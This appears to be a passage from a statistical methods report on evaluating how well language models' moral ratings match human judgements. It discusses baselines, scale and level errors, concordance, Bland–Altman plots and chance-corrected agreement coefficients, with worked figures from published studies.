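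Qwen2.5 7B seems to have a broad signal for "good" that affects ratings it shouldn't affect. Its moral ratings still correlate .97 with people's, because such a signal is enough for a high correlation when most items are very good or very bad. The correlation can't show whether a model represents morality more precisely than that.

### Is telling good from bad really trivial?

I think telling good from bad is moral knowledge, and perhaps the most important part of it. A person has to understand the sentences to code them for the one-bit baseline, and the weak scores of emotion words and older embeddings suggest that word associations alone aren't enough. Someone who wants a model to flag cruel acts may need little more than this distinction. The comparison shows only that a correlation of .99 on these items is no evidence of knowledge beyond good versus bad. A psychologist who wants to replace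 human ratings usually also needs to know how good or bad each act is, because participants aren't needed just to confirm that child neglect is bad and rescuing kittens is good.

Having only 30 items limits some conclusions more than others. The split of r into its two parts is exact arithmetic on the published means, so more items wouldn't change what produced the .991 on these 30. The within-class correlations, however, are poor estimates. Even the difference between −.09 for good acts and .56 for bad ones could be chance (p = .07), so it would be rash to conclude that GPT-4o-mini agrees with human ratings more closely on bad acts.

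*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) uses even fewer points. It correlates models' and people's average judgements of a person across four conditions, in which the person reports wrongdoing internally, externally, publicly or not at all. It estimates the uncertainty by resampling the respondents within each condition. The resulting interval is narrow for how far people think the person acted from duty, but for prosocial motives it covers most of the possible range. The spread of the means probably explains the difference. In the smaller of the two human samples, the four averages for duty run from 2.37 to 5.62, while those for prosocial motives lie between 2.80 and 3.53. Even the narrow interval applies only to these four conditions, because resampling respondents can't show what would happen in a fifth.

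Newer models may order acts within each class much better than GPT-4o-mini does. This is plausible because GPT-4.5 reached .943 on social-norm scenarios that included many middling cases, such as kissing at the movies. However, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports that models preserve human moral categories only weakly. Its reference data record both whether an action belongs to a category such as harm or betrayal and how typical it is of that category. The data draw on more than 250,000 judgements, but the paper uses only entries with a single annotator, so noise may explain part of the weak result. Neither finding shows how well a current model ranks bad acts by badness. A higher correlation on the 30 scenarios couldn't show this either, because .991 is already almost at the ceiling.

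### What the full 464 scenarios could show

The correlation of .95 that Dillion and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the human ratings of their 464 scenarios are distributed. If the difference between good and bad acts accounts for at least 90 percent of the variance, a model could reach .95 by giving all good acts one rating and all bad acts another. If the ratings are spread evenly over the scale, that difference accounts for 75 percent, and a model whose own ratings were spread the same way would need a correlation of .80 within each class to reach .95 overall (own arithmetic). The real distribution is probably somewhere between these cases, since one of the five sources, the corpus of Mickelberg and colleagues, includes many neutral acts.

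The scenarios and human ratings needed to test a good-or-bad rule already exist, and Cho and colleagues have reused them to check their own measure of morality. A few people would first sort the 464 sentences into good, neutral and bad without seeing any ratings. Their labels would show how well a two-value and a three-value rule predict the human ratings. If either rule's correlation with those ratings reaches about .95, GPT-3.5's correlation is no evidence that the model does more than separate the classes. If both fall well short, the model's ratings must also reflect how good or bad the scenarios are.

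The correlations within the good acts and within the bad acts, each compared with its own noise ceiling, would show how much of a model's agreement with people goes beyond telling good from bad. With 200 acts in a class, an observed correlation of .50 would have a 95 percent interval of about .39 to .60 (own arithmetic), much narrower than the 30 scenarios allow. The calculation would also need repeating within each of the five source papers. If one paper collected mostly atrocities and another mostly small favours, a model could raise its correlation considerably by recognising the style of each paper's sentences, without ranking the acts within each paper.

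## Item-mean and item-popularity baselines for individuals, groups and cultures

Some researchers want a model to answer as one particular person would, or as the average woman, pensioner or Indonesian would. This requires predicting how the person or group differs from everybody else. But a model can score highly just by predicting what people in general think of each act.

The *item-mean baseline* predicts that every person or group will give an item its overall average rating. For verdicts and multiple-choice questions, the *item-popularity baseline* always predicts the item's most common answer. Both use far more information about the items than a rule that only labels each one good or bad, but none about who is answering. A model that can't beat them may still have picked up something about a group, but its users would do at least as well by assuming that everyone is average.

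The idea is older than language models. In the 1950s, psychologists measured how well people understand others by asking them to predict how several acquaintances would fill in a questionnaire. Lee Cronbach pointed out in 1955 that a judge could do well just by knowing how people usually answer. He called this *stereotype accuracy* and separated it from *differential accuracy*, which is knowing who will answer which question unusually. Measures of how similar two personalities are have the same problem, because most people describe themselves as more honest than cruel, so even strangers' answers look alike. In 2008, Michael Furr therefore distinguished overall similarity from the distinctive similarity that remains after subtracting the average person's answers, and in 2016 he and Dustin Wood warned that results based on overall similarity often mislead. For much the same reason, researchers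 who build recommender systems use a popularity baseline, which recommends the same most popular films to every user, and a personalised system is only worth having if it does better than that.

### Items, groups and their interaction

Suppose several groups have rated the same items, and xᵢⱼ is the mean rating that group j gives item i. It splits into three parts:

xᵢⱼ = tᵢ + gⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here tᵢ is the item's average over all groups, and gⱼ is how much more leniently group j rates everything. The remainder, cᵢⱼ, is the *interaction*, the part of the rating specific to group j's view of item i. The item-mean baseline predicts only tᵢ.

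An invented example with four acts and three groups, rated from −4 to +4, shows how little the baseline loses by this:

| Act | Group A | Group B | Group C | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Kissing in public | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Skipping a cousin's wedding | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Stealing from a shop | −2.5 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
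| *Correlation with the item means* | .98 | .98 | .99 | |

Group B is stricter than the others, with ratings 0.75 points below average overall. It rates kissing in public 1.5 points below the item mean. Half of that gap comes from its general strictness, and the other half is an interaction, a particular objection to kissing in public.

The same item means correlate at least .98 with every group's ratings. In the table's row for kissing in public, the three groups disagree about whether it is acceptable, but the baseline predicts 0.0 for all of them, so its correlation across groups is undefined.

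A model that predicted group A's ratings for group B, and group B's for group A, would still correlate .92 with each of them. For kissing in public, however, its correlation across the three groups would be −1.

The baseline does so well because acts differ much more than groups do. A group's general leniency doesn't affect a correlation across items, so only the interaction lowers the baseline's score. If T is the variance of the item means and C the variance of the interaction, the baseline's correlation with a group's ratings should be about

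√[T / (T + C)]

The 30 scenarios of Schröder and colleagues have a T of about 8.3. Even if a group's ratings of individual acts typically differed from the average by one scale point, the item-mean baseline would still correlate .94 with them (own calculation).

### The 2023 result for gender and age

GPT-3.5's ratings correlated above .93 with those of every gender and age group in the corpus of Mickelberg and colleagues. This may not mean that the model can stand in for each group, because Dillion and colleagues describe splitting only the human raters and mention no prompt that asked GPT-3.5 to answer as a woman or as a 60-year-old.

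If there was no such prompt, they compared one set of model ratings with several sets of human ones, just as the invented example compares one column of item means with three groups. In that case the model can't have distinguished men from women, because it gave only one set of ratings. The figure shows that the groups resemble each other. If a single set of ratings correlates .93 with two groups' means, those means must correlate at least .73 with each other (own arithmetic), and probably much more.

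The same article cites evidence that most models fail to capture the opinions of Americans over 65 and of very religious people. This is consistent with a high correlation between a model's ratings and those of older people. The model could be wrong about everything that sets older people apart and the correlation could still be above .93, as long as older people agree with everyone else that, for example, child neglect is worse than rudeness.

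A real test would ask the model to rate each act once as a man and once as a woman, and correlate the differences between its two ratings with the differences between men's and women's mean ratings. The corpus may be too small for this test. With 50 men and 50 women per statement, and ratings that vary as much as those of the 30 scenarios, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.32 scale points (own arithmetic). The true differences between men and women could easily be smaller.

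### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Differences between societies are larger than this. The Global Study of Everyday Norms measured them by asking more than 25,000 people in 90 societies how appropriate various behaviours are, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Its 150 scenarios place each of 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, in ten situations. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario. They ran every prompt five times and averaged the answers.

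They began with GPT-5. Before trying the other three models, they preregistered two of its results, meaning that they publicly committed in advance to what they would test. Both held for all three. The table sets the usual correlation within a society beside the one that shows whether a model can tell societies apart:

| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, within a scenario | The same, corrected for noise | Spread of societies, as a share of the measured spread |
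|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .86 | .27 | .32 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | .83 | .24 | .33 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .83 | .23 | .26 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .87 | .33 | .40 | 47% |

The four models only weakly predict which societies are stricter about a given scenario, and they estimate the differences at less than half their real size. Readers who saw only the correlations within a society could have concluded that all four models had learned the norms of 90 societies.

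Noise explains little of this. The ceiling for the correlations across societies is .90, and the corrected figures allow for noise in both the models' answers and the survey's. Correcting the survey's spread for noise raises the models' share of it to only 47 to 54 percent. Within a society, the models spread the scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people do, so they are not simply avoiding extreme numbers.

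Eriksson and colleagues don't score the item-mean baseline, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The models' estimates for a scenario have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 points across societies. This is a little under half the standard deviation of the societies' actual ratings, which must therefore be about 0.6. If societies' ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a predictor that gave every society the 90-society average would typically miss by about half a point (own arithmetic). The models miss by 0.68 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 0.93 (GPT-5.4). This is partly because they tend to rate everything as less appropriate than people do, but even without each society's overall offset, their errors average about 0.65 to 0.79 (own arithmetic from the regional averages). Predicting the 90-society average for every society would therefore probably be more accurate than asking any of these models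 about each society by name.

This comparison gives the baseline a slight advantage, because its averages come from the same survey that the models are tested on. The baseline is still a realistic alternative, since someone who wants to know the norms of a society outside the survey can look up the average of the 90 societies it covered.

The interaction can also be examined separately. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how far each society's rating of each scenario was from that scenario's average, and did the same for the models' estimates. Where a society's deviation is one point higher, the models' deviation is on average only 0.20 to 0.33 points higher (own arithmetic from their regional figures). Survey noise lowers these slopes somewhat, but far too little to explain why they are so low.

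#### Why kissing is easier than talking

The correlations across societies vary widely by behaviour. For GPT-5, they average .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for swearing, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order is nearly the same for the other models.

The survey also asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider its main problem. Models did better on behaviours for which people more often chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense". This relationship holds after controlling for how much societies differ about each scenario (partial correlations of .48 to .54). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which gives models more to learn from. This is plausible because travel advice often warns about kissing in public and rarely about newspapers.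 But with only 15 behaviours, the cause could be something else that kissing, flirting and swearing have in common.

#### Asking in the local language

English prompts might not draw out everything the models have learned about a society. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the prompts for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using a language from each society's survey. Correlations across societies rose by .04 to .12, and the new prompts recovered 22 to 69 percent of the missing spread.

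The wider spread does not necessarily mean more accurate estimates, because a different language may move societies apart simply by changing how a model uses the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled its spread, from 41 to 82 percent of the measured spread, while its correlation rose only from .24 to .29. When Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, each in its own language, the larger differences matched the real ones better than before for two models but not for the other two.

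Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide the cleanest comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether in English or Arabic.

#### Is the survey itself to blame?

The survey's participants were mostly students and don't represent their countries, but two checks suggest that this doesn't explain the models' poor results. Across societies, the students' mean ratings correlate .98 with those of the full samples. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its correlation with the students' ratings was .30, compared with .28 for the general prompt.

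The models also outperformed a smaller share of individuals than GPT-4.5 did in the American study, where it outperformed every participant. Averaged over the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 was more accurate than 46 percent of respondents and Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than 82 percent. In one society, GPT-5.4 outperformed only 2 percent. The two studies used different scales and models, but they suggest that a result for the United States shouldn't be generalised to the rest of the world.

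Researchers can also choose a metric for which the baseline's score is known in advance. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports how often a simulation predicts the right direction of a difference between groups in opinion surveys, and counts a prediction of no difference as half right. The item-mean baseline always predicts no difference between groups, so it would score exactly 50 percent. The simulation scored 84.3 percent on kinds of survey it had been trained on, and a statistical model scored 76.8 percent. Direction is easier to predict than size, so the simulation could get this score even if the differences it predicts are much too small.

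### Simulations of named people

Simulating one person is even harder, because there is no group average to aim for. Researchers usually put what someone has said about themselves into the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* is one of the few studies of this kind to report an item-popularity baseline. In it, 1,052 American adults talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 of these questions. Random guessing would get 35 percent right, while always choosing the sample's most common answer to each question gets 59.3 percent.

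Simulations based only on a person's demographics, such as age, race and party, were 60.4 percent accurate, and those based on a short self-description were 59.7 percent accurate. Neither is much better than predicting the same answers for everybody. Using the interviews raised accuracy to 69.4 percent, and adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it to 72.8 percent. Simulations can therefore clearly beat the baseline, but they need much more information about a person than demographics.

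Five economic games, in which people decided how much money to give away, entrust or contribute, came out differently. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, so hours of interviews and questionnaires brought no gain over the item mean. The usual correlations would hide this:

| Source of the predictions | Correlation across the five games, within one person | Correlation across people, within one game |
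|---|---|---|
| Demographics | .56 | .04 |
| Interview | .48 | .11 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | .90 | .44 |

The demographic simulations look better than the interview ones in the middle column because that column mainly measures how well simulations predict which games people give more money in. The demographic simulations barely predict which people are generous. Personality scores show the same effect. Demographic simulations correlated .73 with people's profiles on five traits, but their average error of 0.65 on a five-point scale was no better than giving everyone the sample's average traits. Combining interviews and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47.

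#### Digital twins on new questions

A *digital twin*, in this research, is a simulation of a real person built from detailed data about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions. They then compared each person's answers with their twin's in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

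They define accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale, so that missing by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83 percent accurate. Correlations are across people, separately for each outcome:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | .20 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | .15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | .08 |
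| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | .00 |

The prompt with no information about the person is close to an item-mean baseline, but it uses the model's estimate of a typical answer instead of the real average. Adding the person's 500 answers improves on it by 1.4 percentage points. The correlation improves more, from .08 to .20, so the twins do capture some differences between people.

Whether the twins would beat the real item mean is a harder test, which Peng and colleagues don't report. Their averages suggest an answer. Measure everything in standard deviations of people's answers, and write d for the distance between the twins' average and people's average, s for the spread of the twins' answers and r for the correlation. The average squared error is then

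1 + d² + s² − 2rs

The item-mean baseline has no spread and the right average, so its error is 1. The twins have a d of about .35 and an r of about .20. Their error is smallest when s, the spread of their answers, equals r, and is then 1 + .12 − .04, or 1.08. So for a typical outcome, the item mean would predict individual people better than their own twins do, whatever the spread of the twins' answers (own arithmetic). An average from about a dozen strangers would do as well as the twins at their best. These figures are averages over many outcomes, and the twins do much better on some, such as feelings of lacking control, where their correlation was .56.

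Newer or different models don't seem to solve the problem. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 but also tried others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was .23. The difference from the interview study probably has more to do with the questions than with the models. The interviews contained the answers to about a tenth of the scored survey questions and some basis for inferring another four tenths. Peng and colleagues' new studies often asked about things that the 500 questions didn't cover.

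Most of these outcomes aren't moral judgements, and it is hard to say whether the twins' correlations would be higher or lower for moral ratings. They were higher for outcomes about conflict and helping others, but lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a person look good.

#### Dividing by a person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so many studies divide a simulation's accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers. According to Peng and colleagues, accuracy in the first results from the interview simulations was 85 percent of people's own consistency over two weeks, and in an earlier test of digital twins it was 88 percent.

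Such figures sound close to perfect, but the division raises the baseline too. In the General Social Survey data, people repeated their answers 79.5 percent of the time. The last column shows how far each predictor gets from the popularity baseline towards that figure:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the distance from the baseline (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
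| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% (own arithmetic) | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 77% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

A demographic simulation at "77 percent of human consistency" is hardly better than a prediction that ignores who the person is. The 92 percent achieved with interviews and survey answers does reflect knowledge of individuals, but it makes the remaining gap look much smaller than it is.

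The random baseline is even higher for digital twins. In the earlier test, they had an accuracy of 72 percent and a normalised score of 88 percent, which implies that people's own consistency was about 82 percent. If consistency was the same in the 19 new studies, random answers would have a normalised score of 77 percent (own arithmetic).

A predictor can be right about a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, for the same reason that reliability isn't the noise ceiling. A perfect predictor would always name the person's usual answer, and people give that answer more often than they give the same answer twice, as in the kidney choices. If the survey questions were all yes-or-no and everyone were equally consistent, agreement of 79.5 percent would imply a ceiling of about 88 percent. The best simulation in the table would then be a little under halfway from the popularity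 baseline to the ceiling (own arithmetic).

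## High correlation with wrong values: differences in level and use of the scale

A model can give nearly every act the wrong rating and its ratings can still correlate highly with people's, because a correlation ignores the ratings' level and spread. In a study in *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues tested for such errors in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the second of which Dillion and colleagues had used. They compared the models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University, where Grizzard works, the predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

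The university's summary includes neither the correlations nor the criterion for a clear difference. The criterion matters a lot, as the 30 scenarios of Schröder and colleagues show (all figures for these scenarios in this section were calculated for this report). With about 187 raters per item, GPT-4o-mini's rating is outside the human mean's 95 percent margin of error on 27 of the 30 scenarios, but more than one scale point from the human mean on only 12. With enough raters, a significance test will detect differences too small to matter, so "52 of 60" could describe large errors or fairly modest ones.

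Grizzard and colleagues also counted the different scores each model gave to the 60 situations. One model used nine and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 values. This comparison is a little unfair, since an average of many people's ratings can fall almost anywhere and a single answer tends to be a round number. Using few values need not lower the correlation much. If the human means were spread evenly over the scale, nine evenly spaced values would be enough for a correlation of .994, by the formula given earlier for sorting items into bands. The problem is giving the same value to situations that people judge very differently, which the university says the models did.

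GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 scenarios clump too, at the ends of the scale. Twenty-five are within 0.4 points of −4 or +4, whereas no human mean is closer than 0.5 points to either end.

### Measuring the error in scale points

The *mean absolute error*, used earlier to compare models with individual people, measures how far off the ratings are. With xᵢ for the human mean of item i, yᵢ for the model's rating and n for the number of items, it is

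MAE = (1/n) · Σ|yᵢ − xᵢ|

For GPT-4o-mini this comes to 0.89 points on the scale from −4 to +4. On 29 of the 30 scenarios, the model's rating is further from the neutral midpoint than people's. The exception is the coat item, which has an apparent stray answer.

An error of that size matters when someone uses the ratings as absolute values. If a company flagged every act rated −3.5 or lower, it would flag 13 of the 14 bad acts using GPT-4o-mini's ratings and none using the human means.

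GPT-4o-mini matches the average of about 19 raters when judged by correlation, but the average of only about two when judged by mean absolute error. The second figure assumes that people's ratings are roughly bell-shaped.

GPT-4o-mini may have answered as a typical person would, since nobody asked it to estimate an average. Human averages lie away from the ends of the scale partly because a few people disagree with the majority or click the wrong button. For example, if 70 percent of raters gave the execution of surrendering troops a −4 and the rest gave it ratings scattered around +1, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the published ones, and GPT-4o-mini's −4.00 would be the most common human answer.

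Asking for the average doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. Eriksson and colleagues asked for averages, and their models still spread the scenarios too widely. GPT-4o-mini does the same here, with 1.3 times the standard deviation of the human means.

### The Bland–Altman plot

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to replace an established measuring technique with a new one. Bland and Altman, in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement*, warned in 1986 that correlations are misleading for this purpose. The plot named after them shows one point per item. Its height is the difference between the two measurements, yᵢ − xᵢ, and its horizontal position is their average. Horizontal lines mark the *limits of agreement*, which should contain about 95 percent of the differences:

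d̄ ± 1.96 · s(d)

Here d̄ is the average difference and s(d) is the standard deviation of the differences. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found this method in 85 percent of the medical studies it covered.

GPT-4o-mini rates the good acts 0.69 points higher than people do on average, and the bad acts 1.11 points lower. These errors mostly cancel, so its average difference from people is only −0.15. On the plot, the bad acts would cluster on the left, below zero, and the good acts on the right, nearly all above zero. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains that a sloping pattern like this appears whenever one measure varies more than the other.

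Such a pattern is easy to miss on an ordinary scatterplot. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) gives an example of the opposite pattern, in which low values are overestimated and high ones underestimated. The rank correlation is .94, and the error is clear on the Bland–Altman plot but not on the scatterplot.

For all 30 scenarios together, the limits of agreement are −2.12 and +1.83. These limits are valid only if the average difference and the scatter are the same along the whole scale, which is clearly not the case here. Calculated separately, the limits are −0.20 to +1.59 for the good acts and −1.87 to −0.36 for the bad ones. The separate limits are a much better guide to what to expect from the model, although each pair is based on only 14 or 16 items.

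### Lin's concordance coefficient

Some researchers want a single number that takes level and spread into account. The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed one in 1989, the *concordance correlation coefficient*:

ρ(c) = 2·s(xy) / [s(x)² + s(y)² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

In this formula, s(xy) is the covariance of the human means and the model's ratings, s(x)² and s(y)² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The coefficient is 1 only if the model gives every item exactly the human rating. For GPT-4o-mini, the covariance is 10.79, the variances are 8.33 and 14.23, and the squared difference between the averages is 0.02, so

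ρ(c) = 21.58 / 22.58 = .956

*Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* shows that the coefficient is Pearson's r multiplied by a penalty. The penalty is

2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

where v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u² is the squared difference between the averages divided by the product of the standard deviations. A model with the right average and the right spread has a penalty factor of 1, which leaves r unchanged. GPT-4o-mini's factor is about .96, almost entirely because its ratings spread too widely.

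A concordance of .956 sounds reassuring. *Manual measurement of SD-OCT images of hyperreflective retinal layers* (2025), a study of eye scans, uses a grading in which anything from .95 to .99 is "substantial" agreement. Yet GPT-4o-mini misses by nearly a point on average. Other predictors for the same 30 scenarios show how little a high concordance requires:

| Predictor | Pearson's r | Concordance | Mean absolute error |
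|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini's ratings halved, plus 2 | .99 | .72 | 1.77 |
| +4 for every good act, −4 for every bad act | .99 | .94 | 1.12 |
| +3 for every good act, −3 for every bad act | .99 | .99 | 0.33 |

The second row is the invented model from the start of the report, the one that rates nothing as unethical. Unlike correlation, concordance penalises this, but .72 is still a generous score. The last row is a one-bit baseline, which beats GPT-4o-mini on both measures of error. Its values of ±3 suit these items particularly well, though. Someone who hadn't seen the human means might have chosen ±4, which does slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini.

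Concordance is so forgiving here because the items are far apart, which is also why the correlation is so high. An equivalent form of the coefficient, which *imply*, a paper on estimating the mixture of cells in tissue samples, uses as its definition, makes the reason visible:

ρ(c) = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference if the ratings were unrelated)

The denominator is the mean squared difference we would expect if the model's ratings were shuffled at random among the acts, so that shaking a baby might get the rating for rescuing a kitten. That would be about 22.6. The actual mean squared difference is 1.0, but almost any predictor that can tell good acts from bad would have a difference that is tiny compared with 22.6. Within the 16 good acts, the concordance is −.03, and within the 14 bad acts it is .05. A study that reports concordance should therefore also report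 the error in scale points.

### Errors that depend on the type of violation

Even a model whose ratings have the right level and spread overall can be too harsh about one kind of wrong and too lenient about another. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, can be used to test for this. Each vignette briefly describes someone breaking a moral or social rule, and each moral violation belongs mainly to one of the five moral foundations listed earlier or to a sixth, liberty. The vignettes were one of five sources for Dillion and colleagues' 464 scenarios. Because nearly every vignette describes a wrong, a model gains little here from telling good acts from bad.

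In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to rate how wrong the acts in 116 vignettes were on a scale from 0 to 4. He compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. For each company and moral foundation, he averaged the differences between the models' ratings and the human means.

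The models ranked the foundations roughly as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. One loyalty vignette describes an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Two years earlier, Dillion and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3.5 failed to condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, which fits the same pattern.

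Kirgis suspects the gap arises because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value, but he has no evidence for this. He also found that each company's larger, more capable models tended to be further from the human ratings than its smaller ones, so a newer model won't necessarily have smaller errors of this kind.

He calls his results preliminary because the comparison uses few vignettes and a single human sample. That sample is also about ten years older than the newest models he tested, and Americans may have changed their minds about some of these acts. His scoring method makes the scores slightly too low for xAI's models and most of OpenAI's. He multiplied each of the three most probable answers by its probability and added up the results, so any probability that the model gave to other answers counts as a rating of 0. This can't explain why the same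 models were too harsh on some foundations and too lenient on others.

### Can a few human ratings correct the model?

Errors in level and spread look easy to fix. A researcher could collect human ratings of a few items, fit a straight line that converts the model's ratings into human ones, and apply it to the other items. Someone who only wants to rank acts from worst to best doesn't need this correction, since level and spread don't affect the order.

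The 30 scenarios support part of this reply. Take just two of them, housing five nieces and nephews (3.40 from people, 3.89 from GPT-4o-mini) and leaving children in a hot car (−3.35 and −3.90). The line through these two points is

corrected rating = 0.03 + 0.87 · (model's rating)

It reduces the model's average error on the other 28 scenarios from 0.92 to 0.51. The best line, fitted to all 30 human means, reduces it to 0.33 and raises the concordance to .99. So the level and spread of GPT-4o-mini's ratings can be corrected, at least on these items.

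However, the corrected ratings are hardly better than a crude rule. Giving every good act the average human rating for good acts, and every bad act the average for bad acts, produces an error of 0.31. With only the two human ratings from the example, giving 3.40 to every other good act and −3.35 to every other bad act produces an error of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the corrected model. A straight line can correct the level and spread of the model's ratings but can't change the correlations within each class, so the corrected ratings add little beyond the distinction between good and bad.

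These scenarios also don't test the line in the middle of the scale, because none of them is neutral. The models that Grizzard and colleagues tested rated neutral acts too favourably. A line fitted only to clearly good and clearly bad acts could miss such an error, so the items used to fit the correction should cover the whole range on which the researcher plans to use the model.

No single correction would remove the errors that Kirgis found. Suppose people rate a cruel remark and a betrayal of one's team both at 2.5, while a model rates them 3.0 and 2.0. Any correction that preserves the model's order still leaves the betrayal rated below the cruel remark. The researcher would need a separate correction for each type of violation, which requires more human ratings and a decision about which type each act belongs to.

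Identical scores are even harder to correct, because any formula that uses only the model's rating, whether a straight line or a curve, must give the same corrected value to the three bad acts that GPT-4o-mini rated −4.00. A psychologist who used the ratings to find equally bad acts for an experiment would treat the three as a perfect match, although people's ratings of executing surrendering troops and shaking the baby differ by a full point.

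Asking the model more often may not separate these three acts, since it gave each of them −4 in all ten of its answers. The probabilities that Kirgis used might do better, because a model that always answers −4 may still give that answer a higher probability for one act than for another. Testing whether those small differences follow the human order takes human ratings of acts that the model scores alike.

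## Chance-corrected agreement on moral verdicts

Many studies ask people and models for a verdict on each case, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", instead of a rating. They usually score a model by the percentage of cases on which its verdict matches the human one. This percentage depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If people call 90 of 100 acts acceptable, a program that always answers "acceptable" agrees with them on 90 percent of the acts. Such a program, which gives every case the most common verdict in the whole set, is called the *majority-answer baseline*.

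A model that identifies six of the ten wrong acts but also condemns six of the 90 acceptable ones agrees with people on six wrong acts and 84 acceptable ones, or 90 percent of the total. Calling every act acceptable also gives 90 percent agreement, but never identifies a wrong act.

### Three definitions of chance

*Chance-corrected agreement* subtracts the agreement that the frequencies of the answers would produce by chance. With p(o) for the observed agreement and p(e) for the agreement expected by chance, it is

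[p(o) − p(e)] / [1 − p(e)]

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The three common coefficients all have this form but calculate p(e) differently.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) keeps each rater's own answer frequencies. If aₖ is the share of one rater's answers that fall in category k, and bₖ is the other rater's share, then

p(e) = Σ aₖ · bₖ

*Krippendorff's alpha* (α) pools the answers of both raters and asks how often two answers drawn from the pool would match. If the pool contains n answers, of which nₖ are in category k, then

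p(e) = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

This version applies when two raters judge every case and the verdicts are unordered. Alpha can also handle more raters, missing answers and ordered categories, where it counts some disagreements as larger than others.

*Gwet's AC1* uses the average of the two raters' shares, πₖ, and the number of categories, K:

p(e) = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that if nearly all answers are the same, few cases were hard enough to need guessing. With two verdicts, the chance level in his AC1 coefficient is therefore .5 when raters use both equally, and it approaches 0 as they converge on one verdict, while kappa's chance level rises from .5 towards 1.

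The two predictors from the example show how much this matters (own arithmetic):

| | Always "acceptable" | Finds six of ten wrong acts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | .00 | .49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −.05 | .49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | .89 | .88 |

Kappa and alpha clearly separate the two. Alpha is slightly negative for the fixed-answer program because pooling assumes that the program and people give each verdict at the same rate, but the program never answers "wrong" and people sometimes do. AC1 scores the fixed-answer program slightly higher, so it is a poor choice for testing whether a model does better than always giving the most common answer.

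### The kappa paradox

Kappa can also mislead. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite moral dilemmas to test whether other models' verdicts would change. Two people then checked 100 of the rewritten texts by answering yes-or-no questions, including whether the rewriting had altered the feature it was supposed to alter. On that question, one person said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times, so they agreed on 98 percent of the texts, but kappa was 0.00.

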